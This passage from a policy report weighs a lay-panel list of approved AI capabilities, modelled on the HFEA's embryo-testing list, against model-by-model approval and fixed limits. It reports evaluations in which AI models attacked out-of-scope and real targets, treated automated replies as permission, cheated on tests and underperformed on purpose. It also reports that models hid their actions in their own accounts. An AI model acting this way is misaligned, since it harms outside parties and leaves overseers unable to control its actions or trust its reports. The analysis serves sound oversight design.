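| Safeguards | The developer checks the user's permission before each test. The model works on an isolated copy unless the owner agrees to a live test. The developer keeps records of every session for a year and closes a user's account after three attempts to reach a forbidden target |
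| Measurement conditions | Testers give the model the same tools, internet access and running time as users will have. With the safeguards on, they make 300 varied attempts to turn it against a forbidden target, and none may succeed. With the safeguards off, it may take over a defended practice network without human help in no more than one run in 20 |
| Reasons | Owners need to find flaws before criminals do. The panel accepts a small risk of misuse by known users, but not the larger risk of opening the capability to the public. Users must confirm a flaw before reporting it, to spare volunteers from false reports |
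| Minority view | Five of the 24 members would have allowed only the owner's own staff to use the model |
| Dates | Approved on 2 November 2026. Expires on 1 November 2027, or earlier if the regulator suspends it after a serious incident |

The figure of 300 attempts has a statistical basis. If the safeguards really failed 1% of the time, testers would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts:

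0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, if the testers are as inventive as the people who would misuse the model. This is hard to check, and a lay panel would have to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

Closing an account after three attempts makes a large difference. Suppose one user in 1,000 tries to misuse the model in a given year. That is 20 of the 20,000 users. If the safeguards fail 1% of the time and each of these people can try 50 times, each has about a 39% chance of succeeding:

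1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

This gives about eight successful misuses a year. With only three attempts each, the chance of success falls to about 3%, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. If the developer offered the same model to 20 million people who misused it at the same rate, there would be about 600 a year. If an entry named the capability but left out the users and the limit on attempts, the panel would know very little about the harm it was accepting.

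The ceiling on what the model can do without safeguards limits the harm from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. But the models that are best at finding flaws are likely to be among the best at exploiting them, so a low ceiling might exclude the most useful models. The panel would have to decide whether better repairs would justify the greater harm a stolen model could do.

Expiry dates suit a list of AI capabilities better than a list of very rare diseases. A company that sells a security tool has a reason to renew its entry every year, so a useful entry would probably not lapse by accident.

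### Why lay people might be good judges

The best argument for the scheme is that it gives lay people a question they can answer. In the example, the evaluator estimates how often the safeguards fail, and the panel decides whether the benefit of 20,000 people finding and repairing flaws justifies accepting one misuse every 20 months. A computer scientist has no special authority on that decision, because it depends on how much people value secure hospitals and banks, and on who they think should bear the risk when a safeguard fails.

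Verity Harding made a similar point in a podcast interview with Michael Fey of 1Password, a software company. Marshall (2024), in *Who's responsible for AI?*, reports her saying that how much a person knows about the technology doesn't make their opinion about AI more or less valid, and that technical knowledge sometimes won't help to decide whether society is happy with a particular use. She told TIME that AI was "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". Some people in that community agree. In the Lords debate of 8 January, Baroness Cass quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said it would be a failure if companies alone made all the judgement calls about how to build AI.

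A list also means the panel doesn't have to make these judgements every time a company releases a model. Once the panel has decided that only authorised testers should have a hacking tool, it has no reason to reconsider when a developer makes the tool 10% faster. If the same citizens had to approve every release, they would spend most of their time on test scores, where they have least to contribute, and many would probably give up.

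The panel would also build up a public record of its reasons. Suppose it refused to open the sample entry to everyone because volunteers could not cope with the number of reports. A developer would know which problem to solve and could come back with a way to filter the reports. Campaigners could use the same reasoning against a different product that shifted work onto unpaid people. After 50 decisions, a newcomer could read what earlier panels had counted as a serious harm, and a panel that wanted to change course would have to explain why.

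Companies might also gain from this. The University of Cambridge's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI. A hospital's security team may be more willing to buy a tool if it can look up what the developer is allowed to sell and on what terms.

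The scheme has a serious gap, however, because developers would apply for approval of capabilities they wanted to sell, but nobody would apply to build a model that escapes human control. The two Hardings use the same history to address different worries. Verity Harding told Fey that talk of human extinction was unhelpful, and she is more concerned with bias, accountability, security and safety. A list suits many of the uses that worry her. Baroness Harding was responding to a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that may evade human oversight, and a list that depends on applications would do little about such systems.

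### The case for signing off each model

The main reason to examine models one by one is that a tendency to evade control would belong to the whole model, whatever its customers used it for. An evaluator with access to the whole model can look for dangers that no application mentions, including those that come from a combination of abilities. A model that can find software flaws, write persuasive emails and work unattended for days may be more dangerous than three separate entries on the list would suggest.

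Several current proposals take this approach. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and requiring companies to open their models for safety testing. Clement-Jones described ControlAI's campaign to have advanced AI licensed and to make developers demonstrate safety before deployment, which he said had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie points out that companies have already agreed to identify and manage risks, including by testing models before deployment. He wants the UK to enforce those promises, and argues that regulating development as well as use could reduce the overall burden of regulation.

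There are few enough models to make approving each one separately practical. According to ministers, the institute had tested more than 30 by January 2026. It opened in November 2023, so it has tested a little over one a month, far fewer than the seven or so items that the HFEA's committee handles at an average meeting. The main practical argument for the HFEA's list is that it avoids repeating the same decision for many families. An AI list would avoid far fewer repeated decisions, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. The saving would be large only if the alternative were to approve every update and every use as well.

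Ministers prefer to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing bodies such as the medicines regulator, because those bodies understand the risks in their own fields. Clement-Jones asked whether this let developers of general AI escape regulation. He argued that regulators could not control a system more intelligent than themselves sector by sector. A list of capabilities falls between the two positions, since each entry covers both what a model can do and who may use it. Engineers would still need to check the model as a whole.

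### The case for limits fixed in advance

Baroness Harding's favourite example, the 14-day rule, is a limit that Parliament fixed in advance, and no committee considers exceptions for particular embryos. The rule is easy to apply because it only requires counting days. If her account is right, it was also easier to agree on because no laboratory could yet grow an embryo for that long, so nobody had to give anything up. A lay panel that considers an AI capability after a company has spent heavily on the model will be under much more pressure to approve it. People who admire this part of Warnock's work therefore have more reason to support fixed limits than a list of approved capabilities.

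Clement-Jones has joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent figures launched at the UN General Assembly to seek international limits on unacceptable risks. One of these limits would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do it safely and the public strongly supports it. ControlAI also wants to prohibit dangerous capabilities.

For AI, it is hard to find something as easy to count as days. The European Union's AI Act comes close. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can check that number, but they can't tell much from it about what the model can do, and a better training method could produce a dangerous model with fewer calculations.

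A limit on capabilities would be more relevant but harder to measure. Viscount Camrose complained on 8 January that governments, companies and researchers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean many different things, and said that regulation would lag behind until they agreed on a definition. A ban on superintelligence faces the same problem. A list of approved capabilities partly avoids it because each entry has its own test. For example, deciding who may look for flaws in a hospital's software doesn't require a definition of general intelligence.

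Fixed limits seem better than case-by-case review by a panel for harms that no benefit could justify, such as giving a beginner the means to start an epidemic. But the ability to find software flaws is valuable or dangerous depending on who uses it, and a single limit would treat all users alike.

### Lists that already exist

Annex III of the EU's AI Act also lists uses of AI, under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system for one of these uses, such as sorting job applications, normally counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage the risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance.

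Annex III therefore has almost the opposite effect to the HFEA's list when something is left off, even by mistake. Clinics may not test for a disease that is missing from the HFEA's list, but the provider of a use that is missing from Annex III avoids the extra duties, unless another part of the Act applies.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed the original list. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the European Commission may add a use within the eight headings if it poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. It may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this does not lower the overall level of protection. Either the Parliament or the member states can block an amendment, and a new heading needs new legislation. The Commission must also consider every year whether the list needs changing, whereas the HFEA has found it hard to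 review its own list even every five years.

Ordinary people take part in this only indirectly. They elect the politicians and can usually comment on draft amendments. An advisory forum includes businesses, academics and civil society groups, but the Act does not give a vote to a panel of citizens.

AI companies keep their own lists of capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing one. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development as well. An internal staff group advises on whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are adequate.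 The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

Anthropic has published several versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The versions in force during 2025 set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic promised stronger security or other safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. Those versions listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. Under those versions, the chief executive and a senior safety officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

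Neither company gives the public a vote on the categories or on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This has advantages, because the people who write the thresholds know the models well and can revise the thresholds within weeks, whereas a panel chosen by lottery would need months of evidence. But each company chooses its own thresholds and does much of the measuring, and it may lose revenue through delay if it finds that its model has crossed one.

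The companies' categories overlap with the controlled fields that the scheme would need, and the regulator could use those categories without accepting the companies' decisions. For example, if a model reached OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity and an independent evaluator confirmed the result, the regulator could require an approved entry for it. The panel, rather than OpenAI, would decide who could use the model and for what.

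## Where AI capabilities differ from genetic conditions

Huntington disease doesn't vary from place to place or year to year, so the HFEA can judge it once and leave clinics to test for it. AI capabilities are much less stable, partly because companies keep releasing new models and partly because a model's abilities depend on the software around it. The comparisons below and the suggested changes to the AI scheme are this report's own. The test results come from AI companies and outside evaluators.

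### One model with two scores

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs public tests of AI, gave it two scores on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of abstract games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

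The setups differed in their "harness", the software that passes information to a model and stores its work. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

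OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

A test of a dangerous ability could have the same problem as the games. Suppose a panel allowed developers to offer only models that scored below 80% on a hacking test. A model like Astra might pass with one harness and fail with another, so the panel would need to know which harness the model's users would have.

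Lay members could easily misread such figures, as journalists did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. That comparison made Astra seem to do about 13 times as well as Sol, but on the standard harness it did about eight times as well.

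A new harness changes what an AI model can do, whereas a new sequencing machine changes only what a clinic can find out about an embryo. Genetic measurements aren't perfectly stable either. The penetrance of BRCA2 variants depends on the population, and the HFEA made its entry for chromosome rearrangements much broader because laboratory methods improved.

The obvious remedy is to specify the setup in the entry. The invented entry for finding software flaws does this by requiring that testers have the same tools and running time as users. This works well if the developer controls the setup, but less well if business customers connect the model to their own software, because one of them may build a better harness than the evaluator did. The model may also improve its own setup. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code.

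Time limits can distort a measurement too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that letting models use more computing power changed both its test results and the apparent speed of progress. In one of its hacking tests, Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

An evaluator should therefore look for the strongest setup that a user could reasonably build, and the panel should leave a margin below the level it considers dangerous. Even with both steps, some uncertainty remains because nobody can be sure that the evaluator found the strongest setup. A wide margin will also exclude some useful models.

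### How a new model performs an approved task

A panel could approve the task of testing software for flaws without knowing how the next model would carry it out. While looking for flaws, the model might attack a system it was not authorised to touch.

AISI tested for this before OpenAI released Astra. It asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in which other AI models simulated every system, so no action reached the real world. It also switched off the classifiers, separate safeguards that block harmful cyber activity, to see what Astra would attempt without them. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran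 supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one against out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. This helped, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Any entry that relies on human permission as a safeguard therefore depends on the model recognising what counts as permission.

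AISI acknowledged that Astra may have behaved differently because it had detected signs of a simulation, a serious limitation of the results. The figures are also for a model without its usual safeguards, so they do not show how often the public version would attack anyone.

OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypot" tests, which gave models very difficult tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra in what seems to be a version of the same evaluation. In an earlier, different set of cyber tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*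 (2026).

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cheating tests, July 2026 | An attempt to use a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task | 12.6% | No figure |
| OpenAI honeypot tests, September 2026 | An attempt to reach the surrounding security systems | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI launch page, September 2026 | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
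| AISI simulations, September 2026 | A complete supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results can all be right, since the tests put the models in different situations and counted different actions. Training may also explain some of the differences. OpenAI based its honeypots on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and it trained Astra to respect security restrictions. A model trained after one kind of failure might avoid that failure but still commit another. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

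The HFEA has no equivalent problem with diseases. Doctors may describe Huntington disease badly, but the gene has the same effects whether or not a laboratory has tested for it before.

If a panel had approved the task after seeing only GPT-5.5's result of zero, the approval would have covered two later models that did worse. The natural response is to re-test each model, which the invented entry already requires. But the entry's tests measure whether a user can misuse the model and whether the model can take over a practice network, so the regulator would need to add a test of whether the model stays within its permitted targets when nobody asks it to leave them.

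Even this assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do this, so it does not show that Astra does it unprompted. But a capability ceiling is not a safeguard if a model can score below it on purpose, so the evaluator would also have to check for deliberate underperformance.

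AISI also pointed out that evaluators have to look for failures that no earlier model has shown. A panel can set a pass mark only for tests that exist. When an evaluator invents a new test, somebody has to decide what result is acceptable, and the first model tested will in effect get an individual decision.

### Seven months from "High" to "Critical"

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. About seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as its first "Critical" model. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

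These are the company's judgements of its own models, so seven months is a rough measure of how fast abilities grew. The final stage was much faster. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days later.

The HFEA's committee meets monthly and takes about 60 working days over an application. An AI panel working at the same pace would have taken until around the beginning of November to decide on an application made on 7 August. About a week later, between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The HFEA's review of its list would be an even worse example to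 follow, because it seems to have started about three years late.

Specialists have trouble keeping up too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

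The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and some standard Windows protections were off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed the test. A panel that used expert forecasts to set an expiry date would probably have set it too late.

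Suppose the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. (AISI puts the doubling time for its own narrow set of cyber tasks at "every few months".) During a 12-month approval, the length would double three times:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The panel would have judged models that could do one hour's work, but by the end of the year the same entry might cover models that could do eight hours' work.

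An entry can set a limit on capability as well as a date, so this problem is less damaging to the scheme than it looks. If an entry requires that a model be unable to break into a stated practice network, a model that can break in isn't covered, whatever the date, and the panel doesn't have to predict when such a model will appear. Rapid progress in AI then leads to more applications to the panel, but it doesn't widen an existing approval without the panel noticing.

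A ceiling needs a working test, though, and building one may be the slow part. Re-testing a model is cheap. Running Zero Energy 12 times on GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, at a median of $168 a run. But two models have now solved Zero Energy every time, so evaluators can't use it to tell which is more dangerous, and a harder version may take months to build.

The regulator would also need to act between meetings. Staff could suspend an entry immediately, but the suspension would end unless the panel confirmed it within, say, 30 days. The time limit matters because suspensions can also cause harm. If the entry covers finding software flaws, hospitals and banks lose the tool while criminals may still have something similar. Staff should normally suspend one model rather than the whole entry, so that customers of other companies don't lose access because one company failed.

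AI companies might accept a wait for approval. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. However, OpenAI could decide how long to pause, and it would probably resist letting a regulator decide.

### Abilities that combine

Approving embryo tests for 2,000 diseases separately did not settle whether a clinic should use whole-genome sequencing to test one embryo for all of them. The main dangers of testing for so many are false alarms and confused couples, and both grow roughly in proportion to the number of tests. By contrast, two AI capabilities can combine to produce a third that neither provides alone.

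Zero Energy is a good example because it required several kinds of knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models drew on protocol analysis, operating systems and cryptography, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI reported that none of its earlier networks had produced this kind of behaviour. A panel might reasonably have approved each of the three subjects for students or software developers.

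The panel could not check every combination. With 50 approved capabilities, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three:

50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225

50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600

Most would be harmless, but nobody could know which ones to ignore without some kind of test.

Defining each entry more narrowly would not help much, because there would be more entries to combine. A developer could keep approved capabilities in separate accounts, so that a model with permission to find software flaws could not also send email. This would limit what one automated system could do by itself. But a person with access to both accounts could still copy results from one to the other, and a company that needed both capabilities for honest work would find the separation very inconvenient.

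Testing the whole model on complete tasks, as AISI did, would be better. The evaluator would not have to list the combinations in advance, because the model would find the useful ones. But the result would apply to that model as a whole, not to any one capability. If the regulator required this test for every entry on the list, each new model would need a general examination before its developer could use the list at all.

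### Harm to people outside the arrangement

Embryo testing most directly affects the couple and the child they may have, though disabled people also have an interest in what the HFEA's list implies about them. An AI agent with internet access can damage a stranger's property, which a mistaken embryo test does not do.

In one example, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks, according to its account of the incident. It had disabled the cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but some took sustained action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions. The instructions named some systems that were out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI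 said this omission may have contributed to the incident.

The Hugging Face break-in also happened during an evaluation, as did incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A list of what developers may offer customers would not have covered these cases, because the harm did not come from a product that a customer had bought.

The HFEA can control embryo testing at the moment of transfer, but AI has no comparable last step. This difference is more basic than the number of victims. A model with tools and an internet connection can cause harm while its developer is still deciding whether to sell it. The licence would therefore have to cover training and testing in the controlled fields as well as sales, and include rules on isolating the systems. Lay members would have little to contribute to most of those rules.

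A duty to report incidents would help with problems the rules missed. A developer might have 24 hours to tell the regulator and the people affected, and the regulator would then warn every other developer using the same entry. AISI found that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing how new models behave. The reports should rely on records of what a model did rather than the model's description of it. When testers asked models in AISI's cheating tests what they had done, the answers often didn't disclose it, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

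Reporting does not compensate anyone, and it works only if somebody notices the harm. Parliament could make licensed developers pay for damage to outsiders, even when the developers were not careless. That would be fair, since the outsiders could not refuse the risk. It would also give developers a reason to choose safer tests before a panel told them to.

### Models that nobody can recall

If the HFEA removes a disease from the list, every UK clinic has to stop testing for it. An AI developer that keeps a model on its own computers can comply with a suspension even faster, by switching off the service for all its customers on the same day.

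The opposite is true once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model works. Anyone with enough computing power can then copy the weights and run the model. A regulator can order the developer to remove the download, but it can't remove copies people have already made. Users can also change the model and remove its safeguards.

Developers can build some protection into a model's weights. AISI examined protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data, and found that this was effective and selective but did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, because controlling access to a tool achieves less if an agent can rebuild it.

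A limit on closed models may also become pointless once open models catch up. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber agency, expects open models to reach the ability seen in Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI.

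On those figures, an entry that restricted a closed model to 20,000 authorised users might control access to its abilities for only about half a year. That would still be useful, because the users could find and repair flaws before criminals had an equally good model, provided that the panel did not take most of that time to choose the users.

An expiry date or a power of suspension has no effect on weights that are already public, so the panel should consider publication separately. Entries on the list could cover only hosted models, and a developer that wanted to publish weights would need an individual decision with a much higher standard of evidence. This would replace the list with case-by-case approval for published weights, but the extra work seems justified because a mistake would be permanent. If a foreign company published weights without asking, the UK could only penalise businesses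 that used them.

### When re-testing replaces the list

Each of these changes makes the scheme safer but leaves the panel with more decisions to make. Narrow entries cover fewer models, entries with short expiry dates apply for less time, and more models fail strict tests and go back to the panel.

Let A be the time the panel spends creating an entry, and D the time it would spend deciding on one model. Let N be the number of models that developers offer under the entry before it expires, and f the share of them that fail a test and need a decision anyway. The evaluator has to test every model under either method, so the testing cancels out. The list saves the panel time when:

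A + f × N × D < N × D, or equivalently A < (1 − f) × N × D

Suppose that creating an entry takes three times as long as deciding on one model. The list then saves time only if the share of models that come back is below these limits:

| Models offered before the entry expires | The list saves time if this share or less comes back |
|---|---|
| 20 | Just under 85% |
| 10 | Just under 70% |
| 6 | Just under 50% |
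| 4 | Just under 25% |
| 3 or fewer | Never |

AISI has tested a little over one model a month. If developers offered models under one entry at that rate, an entry lasting 12 months would cover about 14 models, and one lasting four months would cover about five. The true numbers would be lower, because some developers would not want to use the entry.

The recent results give a rough idea of f. If the entry had allowed out-of-scope attacks in no more than 5% of AISI's simulations, GPT-5.5 would have passed, and Sol and Astra would have failed. If it had excluded any model that could solve Zero Energy, Sol would have passed, and the two Astra models would have failed. Under either rule, two of the three models would have gone back to the panel. At that rate, the list saves time only if more than nine models use an entry, so a 12-month entry just about saves time and a four-month entry does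 not.

Three models from one company, tested without their safeguards, are too few to support a firm estimate. The choice of test also matters, since Astra would have passed OpenAI's honeypots and Sol would have failed them. If progress slowed, f would also fall and the list would look much better.

The panel could save time by letting the evaluator reject a failed model automatically. The developer would then have to improve the model, offer it with tighter safeguards or apply for a different entry. But a company that had spent heavily on a model would have a strong incentive to ask the panel to raise the ceiling instead. If the panel agreed each time, the ceiling would keep rising and the entry would no longer limit the models.

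A second way to save time is to divide the work, somewhat as Parliament and the HFEA's committee do for mitochondrial donation. An AI panel could decide who may use a capability, for what purpose, and how much risk to others is acceptable. The evaluator could then certify models that stay within those limits. The panel's decision might last for years, but each certificate would expire when the model or its setup changed.

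Under this arrangement, models are approved case by case and uses are approved by category. Lay people avoid most of the technical work, but the evaluator has a great deal of power. When AISI's simulations and OpenAI's honeypots rank the same two models in opposite orders, whoever chooses the test largely decides which model passes.
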